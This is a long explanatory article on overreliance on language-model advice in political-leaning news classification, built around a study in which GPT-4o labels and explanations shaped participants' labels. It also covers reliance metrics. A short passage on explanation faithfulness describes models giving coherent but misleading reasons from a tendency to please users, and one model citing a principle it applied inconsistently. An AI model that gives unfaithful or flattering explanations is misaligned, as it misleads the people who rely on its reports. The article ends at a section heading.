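# Overreliance on language-model advice in news classification: how explanations and confidence change people's labels

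## Labelling news with a model's advice: the task and the basic terms

News classification means labelling a news article by its subject, whether its claims are true, or its political leaning. People do this by hand for research datasets, fact-checks and ratings of news outlets. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to generate new text, can also label articles and generate reasons for its labels. People who work with such a model often see its label before choosing their own. This may help them catch a mistake, or it may lead them to a wrong label. Researchers call it overreliance when people follow advice that is wrong.

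Take an invented snippet, the opening of a local story:

> The state senate voted on Tuesday to raise the minimum wage to $18 an hour. Supporters cheered from the gallery. Owners of small restaurants, already squeezed by rising rents, warned that the increase would force them to cut shifts or close.

A reader, Ana, is asked to label a news snippet Left, Center or Right. She can't see which outlet ran the story. She picks Center because the text reports a vote and a reaction to it, and she rates her confidence 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. She is then shown a language model's answer, which is Right, with the explanation that the story dwells on harm to business owners and includes no argument from the supporters. Ana rereads the snippet, finds the point fair, changes her label to Right and raises her confidence to 6.

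Ana's first answer is the initial label and her second is the final label. The model's label and its reasons together are the advice. To score these labels, a researcher also needs a reference label, the answer that the study counts as right. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, gave 124 people tasks of this form, with advice from OpenAI's model GPT-4o. In their experiment at the University of Delaware (the Delaware news study), the reference label was the leaning that AllSides, an American company that rates news outlets, assigns to each story's publisher. If AllSides rates the publisher of Ana's snippet as Center, her initial label matched the reference label and she then changed it.

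### Who labels news, and why they bring in a model

Researchers who build datasets need thousands of labels, and good ones take a long time to make. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), two experts with postgraduate degrees in subjects such as political science placed each news article on a seven-point scale from very left to very right, and a third person settled their disagreements. This produced 4,434 articles labelled left, neutral or right. Other researchers reuse existing labels. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) uses 9,830 articles that AllSides' in-house team had labelled one by one, through several rounds of review.

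A model can do part or all of this work. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) identifies news aggregators and media monitors as groups that want to know how coverage leans but cannot pay for a human label on every article. Its method combines models' labels with a sample of human labels. It used about 483 human labels to estimate the average leaning of 8,296 articles to a fixed precision. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), three models did all the labelling, assigning Left, Centre or Right to coverage of the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

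A middle option is for a person to review the model's label, as Ana does. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, explain that this appeals because the work is repetitive, crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) are difficult to manage, and checking a plausible label seems faster than choosing one. In their own experiment, which used transcripts of community conversations rather than news, annotators averaged 54 seconds per item without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question.

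Language models appeal to fact-checkers and moderators because people and models can divide the work. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining human judgment with language models and other neural networks improved the detection of misinformation. They also describe moderation systems that flag likely problem posts while people supply the context. Neither point is evidence of how many newsrooms or platforms work this way.

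Services that rate outlets are more guarded. Media Bias/Fact Check states that AI tools do not evaluate evidence or assign its ratings, that staff may use them only for light copyediting, and that a human editor approves every report. Ad Fontes Media, which charts outlets by bias and reliability, uses panels of three analysts, one each from the left, right and center. Each analyst scores an article before seeing the other two scores, and then the three try to resolve their differences. If large gaps remain, a second panel rates the article. This is Ana's procedure with colleagues in place of the model. In February 2026, AllSides (2026) introduced a review method in which raters score a sample of content independently; its older reviews usually relied on a panel discussion. These companies evidently think it matters whether raters hear another opinion before or after forming their own.

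### Topic, truth and political leaning

How far anyone can check Ana's final label depends on what the label is about.

If the task were to label the snippet's topic, a reader could choose the label almost entirely from the text. The snippet is about wages, and a reader unsure whether to label it politics or economy could check the category definitions. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues count topical news classification as an objective task, one that leaves little to interpretation.

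Truth is different, because the answer lies outside the snippet. Ana cannot learn from the three sentences whether the senate voted on Tuesday for $18. She needs a record of the vote. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of labelling text with language models, includes a task of this type, which uses articles examined by the fact-checking sites PolitiFact or GossipCop. Journalists and subject experts judged whether the articles were fake or real, and people who dispute such a verdict do so by producing evidence.

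The same study also has a task with Left, Right and Center labels, using ratings from AllSides. The record of a vote can't show that Ana's snippet leans right. The experts who labelled articles on the seven-point scale had instructions to weigh partisan language, political alignment and the choice of issue, and in her snippet those cues conflict. The American left supports a higher minimum wage, but the sympathetic detail ("already squeezed by rising rents") is about the employers. Two careful readers could weigh these cues differently without either missing anything.

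Ratings of whole outlets can also be borderline. According to AllSides' *AP's Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026), the Associated Press moved from Left to Lean Left in May 2026 when its weighted score went from −3.02 to −2.93, after five years of moving back and forth across the boundary between the two ratings. A dataset with five labels would give the same AP article a different label after the review, while one with only three would label it Left both times. So for political leaning, "wrong advice" can only mean advice that differs from the reference the researchers chose, and whether a publisher's rating is a fair reference for a single article is disputed.

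### Answering before the advice, or with it

Ana's task follows what researchers call the two-step design, in which a person answers, sees advice, and can then revise the answer. It comes from an older experimental framework, the judge-advisor system, in which one party advises and the other decides. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the design in its usual form, with a confidence rating on a seven-point scale after both the initial and the final answer. In the one-step design, the person sees the advice with the item from the start and answers once. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured how well people tell good advice from bad. Twenty used two or more steps, and four used the one-step design, often as one of several experiments in the paper.

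The reason for this preference is that two answers from the same person show whether the label changed and in which direction, and the two confidence ratings can show a shift even when the label stays the same. If Ana had seen the snippet and the model's "Right" together and answered Right, nobody could tell whether she would have chosen it without the advice.

A one-step study can partly measure how advice changes people's labels by including a control group that sees no advice, as Schroeder and colleagues did. Suppose 40 of 100 people label a snippet Right without help, and 60 of another 100 do so when they can see that the model labelled it Right. If people were assigned to the groups at random, the advice probably explains most of the gap. But these totals don't show which people the advice influenced, or whether it pushed some of them away from the model's label. Perhaps 20 people moved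 towards the model's label, or perhaps 30 did and 10 moved away from it.

The two-step design has its own weakness. Ana reads the snippet twice, and the second reading alone can change her answer. To separate this effect from the effect of the advice, a study would need another group that answers twice without ever seeing advice.

Answering first may also change how people treat the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had their 400 participants answer before seeing the advice. They reasoned that crowdworkers have no stake in the questions and have less reason to think for themselves if they see the advice at once, so one-step studies may report artificially high overreliance. The two-step design resembles a student checking her finished homework against a chatbot, while an annotator who opens a page of pre-filled labels is closer to the one-step design.

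*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two directly, though with 19 veterinary radiologists and X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's findings together with the image (the one-step group), and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the findings (the two-step group). Final answers matched the system's in 91 percent of cases in the one-step group and 89 percent in the two-step group. The gap is small partly because most of the 33 possible findings were absent from most images, and everyone agreed on those. When the system flagged a finding as present, the one-step group agreed 71 percent of the time and the two-step group 65 percent. The two-step group changed only 70 of its 10,560 provisional answers, including about 5 percent of those that had differed from the system's.

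On the findings with the most dependable reference diagnoses, the two-step group's caution made them more accurate when the system was wrong (66 percent against 62) but less accurate when it was right (94 percent against 96). With 19 people, differences this small are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

Other comparisons are mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises studies in which making a provisional decision reduced reliance on erroneous advice, but adds that experts who decide first also make less use of advice that is better than their own judgment. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, that found no difference between the designs. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), deciding first gave no visible protection when the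 explanation then gave reasons against the specific choice the person had just made. Still, if people do tend to keep their first answers, the number of switches in a two-step news experiment probably underestimates how much the same advice would influence people who see it from the start.

### Trust, reliance and anchoring

Trust is an attitude, here what Ana believes about the model, while reliance is the behaviour of following its advice when she answers. Raees and Papangelis distinguish the two because they often diverge. Ana might say in a survey that she suspects the model of political bias, yet still follow its advice and enter Right because it is late and she has forty snippets to go. She would then be relying on a model she does not trust, and a questionnaire about trust would not measure that reliance.

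Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong. With Center as the reference label, Ana overrelied when she moved to Right. Underreliance is rejecting advice when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. If the reference label had been Right and Ana had stayed with Center after reading the model's reasons, she would have underrelied. Bo and colleagues connect underreliance with algorithm aversion, a general distrust of automated advice that leads people to ignore useful recommendations along with bad ones.

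Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to stay close to the first answer they see, especially when that answer is plausible. If Ana had seen the word "Right" above the snippet before reading it, she might have taken the restaurant owners' complaint as a sign of slant and never considered Center. A correct anchor does no harm to her label. Her own initial label can also act as an anchor, which would explain why the radiologists revised so little. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of order, in which 278 people judged products on Amazon. AI summaries of customer reviews had more influence on people who saw them before the reviews than on those who saw them after, while the reviews themselves had about the same influence in either position.

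None of these terms means the same thing as agreement. If Ana had labelled the snippet Right before she saw the advice, her final label would match the model's without the advice having influenced it. Such overlap is common. In the Delaware news study, labels matched GPT-4o's in about 61 percent of tasks before people saw the advice and in about 72 percent afterwards. Some of the agreement was also with advice that matched the reference label, and people are meant to follow advice when it is good.

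Eight of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review report how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether the advice was correct. Even when researchers know the advice was wrong, they differ on what counts as overreliance. Suppose Ana first chooses Right, the model also suggests Right, and the reference label is Center. An older method counts this as overreliance because her final label repeats the model's error, while a newer one excludes it because she had no disagreement with the model to resolve. Political leaning adds another problem, because the reference label is itself a convention. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues therefore treat the rise from 61 to 72 percent as a sign of GPT-4o's influence, and argue that nobody can call it inappropriate reliance without a defensible benchmark.

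## How the news experiment was run and how good the advice was

In late August 2024, Wang and colleagues recruited 124 participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and split them into two groups of 62. One group (Brief) saw a one-sentence explanation with each of GPT-4o's labels, and the other (Detailed) saw three bullet points. The participants were in their mid-forties on average, and most called themselves regular news readers. Democrats outnumbered Republicans 68 to 21. More than half strongly disagreed that they had used AI for labelling before.

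### What the participants did

AllSides publishes roundups of three stories about the same event, one each from an outlet on the left, in the center and on the right. Wang and colleagues collected 17,166 of these stories and picked 20 recent sets by hand, for a total of 60 articles from May to July 2024 on subjects such as elections, public health and technology. They gave each participant one set at random, with its three stories in random order, and did not tell participants that a set held one story of each leaning.

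Participants read a headline and a snippet averaging 77 words, which was either a summary or the article's first paragraph. The researchers hid the outlet's name from both the participants and the model because they wanted labels based on the text, and someone who knows that a story comes from Fox News can label it without reading it.

Participants labelled each story in two steps, as Ana did, and rated their confidence on the same 7-point scale both times. They also wrote at least 50 characters with the final label on why they agreed or disagreed with the AI. A delay on the "Next" button discouraged people from clicking straight through, and the session was limited to 15 minutes. The 124 participants each labelled three stories, which gave 372 pairs of initial and final labels, or about six per article.

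The experiment had no group that answered twice without advice, so a second reading alone may account for some of the changed labels. It also had no group that saw a label without an explanation. Wang and colleagues recommend that later studies separate the effects of the label, the explanation and the second reading.

### How often the model matched the reference labels

Before the experiment, the researchers tested GPT-4o on an older public collection of 34,737 full articles from AllSides, averaging 968 words each. With a short prompt that only defined the three labels, the model matched the reference label on 62 percent of articles. The match rate fell to 59 percent with a prompt that included long lists of indicators, such as support for food stamps or for gun rights, and to 51 percent with a prompt that made the model criticise its own first answer.

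The best result, 68 percent, came from a prompt that listed outlets by leaning (The Atlantic under Left, BBC News under Center). The researchers had withheld the outlet's name, but a full article may well mention it, so the list may have let the model label the publisher instead of the writing. Wang and colleagues were similarly worried that the model might pick up on keywords without analysing the article, and they used the short prompt for the experiment.

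The model did much worse on snippets. With the same short prompt, it matched the reference label 45 percent of the time when it returned only a label, and about 42 percent when it was also given the headline and asked to explain its label, as in the experiment. Each label applies to a third of this collection, so random guessing would score 33 percent. The advice did somewhat better on the 60 articles chosen for the experiment, matching the reference label in 184 of the 372 decisions, or 49 percent. The participants' own initial labels matched it 47 percent of the time, so by this measure they had almost nothing to gain by copying the model.

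Wang and colleagues attribute the drop on snippets to missing context, which is plausible. The opening of a news story mostly reports the event, and slant often appears later, in who gets quoted, how much room the other side gets, and what the writer leaves out. In Ana's snippet, the model's reason for Right was that supporters of the minimum wage make no argument, but they might make several later in the article. The reference label depends on the publisher, so it stays the same however little of the article anyone sees. If a left-leaning outlet opens with a plain paragraph that any newspaper could have run, Left is still the matching answer.

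Length is probably not the whole explanation, though. The two collections contain different articles, and the older one has a label for each article while the newer one uses the publisher's rating. Two trained researchers who labelled the 60 experimental articles matched the reference labels on 90 and 82 percent of them, so the snippets seem to have contained more evidence than GPT-4o used.

### Whether newer models do better

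GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and is now an old model. Results so far are mixed on whether its successors have fixed the problem.

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested nine newer models on 12,000 articles from the same older collection, with equal numbers of each label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, labeling 48.0 percent of the articles correctly, followed by GPT-5 at 47.5 percent. Ministral 3 did worst at 33.5 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Even with the article text, none of the models did better than GPT-4o did on the snippets in the Delaware experiment.

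It's hard to see any progress in these numbers since GPT-4o scored 62 percent, but they don't show that models have become worse, because the prompts and the mix of articles differed. The commercial models also used the Center label very often. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may push models towards cautious, centrist answers, but they did not test this explanation. Advice that favors Center would often match the first choice of a reader like Ana who starts at Center, including when the reference label is Left or Right.

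Newer models look better when judged against labels from people who read each article. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compared several models' labels with those of its experts using macro-F1, a score that weights the three labels equally and reaches 1 only if every article is labeled correctly. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.74 with the best prompt, whereas GPT-5 scored 0.45 in the test by Kennedy and colleagues. With a different prompt, GPT-5.4-mini fell to 0.49, so the wording of the prompt can matter about as much as the choice of model. The pair of models that the researchers chose found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones.

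Training a model on the rater's own labels also helps. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, training on labels from AllSides raised the macro-F1 of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, from 0.50 to 0.72. The researchers also estimated how far a warmer tone towards Donald Trump moves an article's label to the right, where 1 is a full step from Left to Center or from Center to Right. For AllSides' own raters the shift was 0.14, an estimate that narrowly missed statistical significance. For GPT-4o-mini it was 0.26 before training and 0.16 after. The untrained model apparently put too much weight on whether an article was nice about a politician, a cue that is easy to spot and cite in an explanation.

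At the other extreme, *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each agreed with an expert on more than 97 percent of 99 articles. The expert had picked 47 left-leaning and 52 right-leaning articles from two outlets with known positions, and no Center articles. So models can separate left from right when the cases are clear. The main difficulty seems to be deciding when an article leans enough to stop being Center, and that is also where AllSides and a careful reader are most likely to disagree.

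A current model might therefore give better advice than GPT-4o on openly partisan stories but still do poorly on a snippet like Ana's. None of these tests used 77-word snippets, so there is no newer figure to replace the 49 percent from the Delaware news study.

### The two explanation formats

For the Brief format, Wang and colleagues extended the short prompt to request one short sentence explaining the choice. For the Detailed format, they requested three bullet points on the strongest indicators, and suggested tone and content, mentions of political figures or organisations, policy stances, and "the typical political bias of the publication". The last suggestion is a flaw because the model did not have the publication's name. To follow it, the model had to guess the outlet from the text or write something general about the sources, and participants could not check such a guess because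 they did not know the outlet either.

Across the 60 articles, the Brief explanations averaged 25 words and the Detailed ones averaged 54, about 70 percent of the length of the average snippet. The longer explanations did not necessarily contain more evidence. For an article about Juneteenth, the American holiday that marks the end of slavery, the Brief explanation was that the text presents facts without a strong political bias. The Detailed explanation included the same point and also described the sources as "authoritative and educational" and the tone as informative.

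The researchers also used automatic measures to compare the formats across their wider collection, where Detailed explanations were longer still, at 82 words. On the Flesch reading ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, Detailed explanations averaged 38 and Brief ones 32. Both scores count as difficult, but Brief explanations scored lower, probably because they fit the whole case into a single dense sentence.

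They measured coverage with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. Brief explanations stayed slightly closer to the article (precision 0.860 against 0.842), while Detailed ones covered slightly more of it (recall 0.830 against 0.821). These gaps are statistically significant, but with thousands of articles almost any gap would be, and a reader probably wouldn't notice them. BERTScore also doesn't measure whether an explanation supports the right label, so a well-written case for the wrong one could score just as high.

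A more serious problem for comparing the groups is that the two formats came from separate runs of the model, which produced different labels for 8 of the 60 articles. One article was labeled Right for the Brief group and Center for the Detailed group. Two people in different groups who disagreed about that article might have been responding to the labels rather than the length of the explanations. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their comparison as between two packages of label and explanation. Overall, the advice matched the reference label in 47 percent of decisions in the Brief group and 52 percent in the Detailed group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The Detailed group changed labels more often, and this difference remained when the researchers left out the eight articles.

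### Where the reasons come from

A language model builds its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Once the answer contains the word "Right", the likely continuation is a list of reasons for Right. Ana's snippet has conflicting cues that could supply reasons for Left, Center or Right. All three explanations would read smoothly, so smoothness is no evidence that a label is correct.

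If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the label. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the eight mismatched articles: the longer reasoning behind a Detailed explanation may lead the model to a different answer.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that there is reason to doubt the faithfulness of models' explanations of their own answers, because a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without information about how that process went. It adds that asking for reasons can change the answer, and that models sometimes produce coherent but misleading reasons because of bias, invented content or a tendency to please the user.

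Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic, and they have a test. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. They gave a model a case, such as a patient's record, and collected its answer and explanation. Then they took a second case that differed in one or two details, and asked other models to predict the first model's answer to it, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

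(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation raises accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so its score is 30 percent.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ran from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations scored about 2 to 4 points higher than those other models wrote for the same answer. This counts against the strongest version of the sceptical view, since a model with no information about its own workings should have no such advantage. The advantage is small, however, and between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led every predicting model to get the second case wrong. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve,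 citing a principle of avoiding active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

It is unclear how far this applies to news. Most of the cases were short records of patients, employees or bank customers with a yes-or-no answer, and GPT-4o was not tested. Scores also varied widely by subject, from 43 percent on diabetes to 6 percent on moral dilemmas like the one with the car. Judging political leaning seems closer to a moral dilemma than to a diagnosis, so the average may well be too high for explanations of news labels.

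An explanation can be faithful even when the label is wrong. If GPT-4o treats complaints from employers as a sign of a right-leaning article, its explanation to Ana accurately describes a crude rule. With access to the model, she could test this by replacing the restaurant owners with nurses who fear for their jobs and checking whether the label changes. Participants in the Delaware news study saw only a fixed explanation, so they had to judge it by how well it fitted the snippet.

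## Telling helpful changes of label from misleading ones

After reading GPT-4o's advice, participants in the Delaware news study changed 51 of their 372 labels, or 14 percent. The Brief group made 14 of these changes and the Detailed group made 37. The switching rate doesn't show whether the changes were correct, because fixing a mistake and dropping a correct label both count as a switch.

Accuracy scores also fail to distinguish helpful changes from misleading ones. The Brief group matched the reference label in 79 of 186 decisions both before and after the advice, and the Detailed group matched it in 94 of 186 both times. These scores stayed the same even though 19 labels changed to the reference label, 19 changed away from it, and 13 changed from one non-matching label to another. The Brief group had 5 changes in each direction, and the Detailed group had 14, so the gains and losses cancelled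 out within each group.

The gains and losses cancelled out because the advice matched the reference label about half the time. Participants' own matches with the reference label rose from 125 to 140 of 184 decisions when the advice was right, and fell from 48 to 33 of 188 when it was wrong. If the model had been right in 80 percent of decisions and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have risen by about 5 percentage points, and it would have been easy to credit them with using the advice well. Accuracy after advice therefore depends on how good the model is as well as on how people respond to it.

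Comparing only the final scores would be even worse. The Detailed group finished at 51 percent and the Brief group at 42 percent, but that gap existed before anyone had read an explanation, so it is not evidence that longer explanations help.

### Eight possible outcomes

To find overreliance, a researcher needs to know, for each decision, whether the advice, the initial label and the final label each matched the reference label. These three facts combine in eight ways, and the counts that Wang and colleagues published cover all eight.

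| Advice | Initial label | Final label | Brief | Detailed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | 56 | 68 | Kept a correct label that the model shared |
| Correct | Correct | Wrong | 0 | 1 | Left a correct label that the model shared |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | 4 | 12 | Helpful change, with the advice |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 27 | 16 | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | 18 | 12 | Kept a correct label against the advice |
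| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | 5 | 13 | Misleading change |
| Wrong | Wrong | Correct | 1 | 2 | Helpful change, against the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 75 | 62 | Wrong before and after |

If AllSides rates the publisher of Ana's snippet as Center, her change from Center to Right belongs in the sixth row. There were 18 such misleading changes and 19 helpful ones. In three of the helpful changes, the person switched to the reference label even though the model had recommended a different one.

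The last row is the largest, and the older and newer definitions of overreliance count it differently. After wrong advice, the final label matched the model's in 127 of 188 decisions. The older definition counts all 127 as overreliance. In 101 of them, however, the person had chosen that label before seeing the model's advice, so the newer definition counts only the 26 in which the person adopted a wrong label from the model. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use the older one, ten use the newer one, and two use a third approach.

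### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that use only the rows in which the person and the model disagree and one of them is correct. They tried them out in an experiment with 200 participants. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which applies the same measures to spotting deceptive reviews, writes them as ratios of counts. In words:

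Relative AI reliance = changes to the correct answer after correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong initial answer and correct advice

Relative self-reliance = correct answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all cases with a correct initial answer and wrong advice

Both measures are needed because someone who copied the model every time would score 100 percent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, while someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. A person who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

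Wang and colleagues do not report either measure, but the table above contains the counts for them:

| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 4 of 31 (13%) | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 18 of 23 (78%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |

People in the Detailed group accepted correct advice about three times as often as those in the Brief group, but they also gave up more than half of their correct labels when the model was wrong. The Brief group mostly kept their labels, whether right or wrong. The counts are small enough that one more correct label kept in the Detailed group would have raised its relative self-reliance by four points. Each participant also made up to three of these decisions, so the decisions are not fully independent.

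*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) did find the trade-off. Relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the AI's answer, but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with the gain anywhere from 0.3 to 32.9 percent and the loss anywhere from 1.0 to 24.6 percent.

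A single score that combines cases of correct and incorrect advice can hide misleading changes of label. If the advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from AI that draws on more than one kind of input, and found that adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it and got the answer right 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

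### Changes that both measures leave out

Suppose the publisher of Ana's snippet leans left. Her initial label, Center, and the model's advice, Right, are then both wrong, and she follows the model from one wrong label to another. Her decision doesn't count towards relative AI reliance, which requires correct advice, or relative self-reliance, which requires a correct initial label. In the Delaware news study, 11 decisions were changes from one wrong label to another after wrong advice, 3 in the Brief group and 8 in the Detailed group. This can't happen in a task with only two labels, because changing a wrong label always gives the right one.

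These people may still have been following the model, so it helps to count switches to the model's label directly. Participants initially disagreed with the model in 144 decisions and switched to its label in 42 of them. Of those switches, 16 were to the reference label and 26 were to a different label.

When people in the Detailed group disagreed with the model, they adopted its label in 12 of 28 cases where it was correct (43 percent) and 20 of 48 where it was wrong (42 percent). In the Brief group, the figures were 4 of 31 (13 percent) and 6 of 37 (16 percent). The Detailed group adopted the model's label more often, but neither group followed correct advice noticeably more often than wrong advice.

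No group answered twice without advice, so a second reading could explain some of the changes. Among the 228 decisions in which the person already agreed with the model, only 3 labels changed. Among the 144 disagreements, 48 changed, 42 of them to the model's label. Each person had two other labels to choose from, so random changes would have matched the model's label about half the time. A more careful second reading might have led some people to the model's answer without advice, but it is unlikely to explain most of the pattern.

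The paper's text does not always match its tables. Wang and colleagues write that 29 decisions shifted towards GPT-4o's label after wrong advice, and that another 11 moved between two non-matching labels. The table shows 18 misleading changes and 11 changes between wrong labels, so the 29 already include the 11. The 29 also include three changes to a label the model had not recommended, so 26 decisions moved to the model's wrong label.

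They also write that people kept their "original aligned labels" in 126 decisions after wrong advice, but the table lists those 126 as labels that differed from the reference both before and after the advice. People kept a correct label after wrong advice in 30 of 48 cases. That percentage is close to the 67 percent in the text, but a reader who relied on the 126 would think people had resisted the model four times as often as they did. A smaller error is that the text gives the final match rate as "approximately 50%", while the table has 47%.

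### When the answer is a number

Ana can't move a third of the way from Center to Right. If she were estimating a number she could, and researchers then usually measure her reliance by the weight of advice:

(final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a reader estimates that a person wrote 40 percent of an article and a computer wrote the rest. The model estimates that a person wrote 80 percent, and the reader changes her estimate to 50. She has moved 10 points of a possible 40, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

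In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) gave this task to 87 students at the University of Osaka. The students read 30 Japanese news articles. People had written some of them, the old language model GPT-2 had written others, and in the rest GPT-2 had continued a text that a person began. After each estimate, the student saw another from either GPT-4 or a fellow participant. Students gave GPT-4's advice an average weight of 0.592 and their peers' advice 0.326, although the two sources were almost equally accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect and answering "50" every time scores 0.603, GPT-4's advice averaged 0.721 and the students' advice 0.719.

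People can evidently give very different weights to advice of about the same quality. In further sessions in 2025, students gave slightly more weight to linguists (0.551) than to ChatGPT (0.505), even though the linguists' estimates averaged only 0.692. Fu and Hanaki are reluctant to compare the linguists' accuracy with the others' because the linguists were not paid based on their performance. The students, however, did not know that.

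Weight of advice, like a switching rate, doesn't show whether a change made an answer better or worse. Ana's change made her answer worse if a person wrote 40 percent of the article, as she first estimated, but better if the true figure was 80 percent. The weight is 0.25 in both cases, so a researcher who wants to know whether the advice helped must also compare the first and final answers with the truth, as Fu and Hanaki did.

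The formula also divides by zero when the advice equals the initial answer, and Fu and Hanaki had to drop 116 of 2,610 observations for this reason. When the two are merely close, the result can be absurd. For example, a person who starts at 50, sees 52 and ends at 60 has a weight of 5. As a check, Fu and Hanaki separately analysed whether people used the advice at all and how far those who used it moved. A wide gap between the advice and the initial answer made people more likely to use the advice, but those who used it gave it less weight.

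### When following wrong advice was reasonable

So far we have judged decisions by how they turned out, which can be unfair. If a forecaster who is usually right predicts rain, taking an umbrella is sensible even if the afternoon stays dry.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their measure around this objection. They argue that the usual definition, which calls for following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, mixes two skills: judging how often the model is right, and recognising the cases in which it is more likely to be right than the person is. The definition also treats all mistakes alike, even though following wrong advice is a serious misjudgement if the person was far more likely to be right than the model, and a minor one if their chances were about equal.

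Their measure starts from the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. It then compares the person's score with two others. The baseline is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks whichever is more likely to be correct.

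The gap between the benchmark and the person's actual score has two parts. To separate them, Guo and colleagues again imagine the ideal decision-maker, but require her to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The amount her score drops under this restriction is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest of the gap is discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

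A reanalysis of an earlier experiment with questions from the American law school admission test found that people had relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would. This excess reliance lowered their performance very little, although the original researchers had suspected it was why explanations didn't help. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

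The published counts from the Delaware news study are enough for a rough version of this analysis. Participants' initial labels matched the reference in 173 decisions and the model's labels matched it in 184, so the baseline is 184, the score for copying the model every time. Choosing the correct label whenever either the participant or the model had it would have scored 232. Participants' final labels matched the reference in 173 decisions, the same as their initial labels and below the baseline.

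The two groups missed matches for different reasons. The Brief group reached 79 of a possible 110 matches. It adopted the model's label only 10 times, and even if all 10 had been well chosen, it would have reached just 89. So 21 of its 31 missing matches come from following the model too rarely and 10 from following it on the wrong occasions. The Detailed group reached 94 of a possible 122. It adopted the model's label 32 times, enough to cover all 28 disagreements in which the model was correct, so all 28 of its missing matches come from poor choices about when to follow.

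By this standard the Detailed group did not overrely, in the sense of following advice too often, despite its 13 misleading changes. However, the figure of 232 assumes a decision-maker who can always tell who is correct, which no reader could do from 77 words. Guo and colleagues treat a figure like this as an upper limit, and also calculate a more cautious one by grouping similar cases. A realistic benchmark for the news task would be lower than 232, perhaps much lower.

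In the 144 disagreements, the model's label matched the reference label 59 times, the participant's matched it 48 times, and neither matched it 37 times. Participants who could not tell when the model was right would therefore have done slightly better by following it than by keeping their own labels. But following it in every disagreement would have gained only 11 matches across the whole experiment, or 3 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say that overreliance is a lesser concern in this situation, because any level of reliance leads to about the same score.

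It is hard to blame Ana for her decision. Her adviser was about as good as she was, its reason fitted the text, and she had no record of its past performance, so either changing or keeping her label was reasonable. The pattern across many people is easier to criticise. If the explanations had helped readers weigh the evidence, both groups should have accepted good explanations more often than bad ones, but neither group did.

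### What "wrong" means for political leaning

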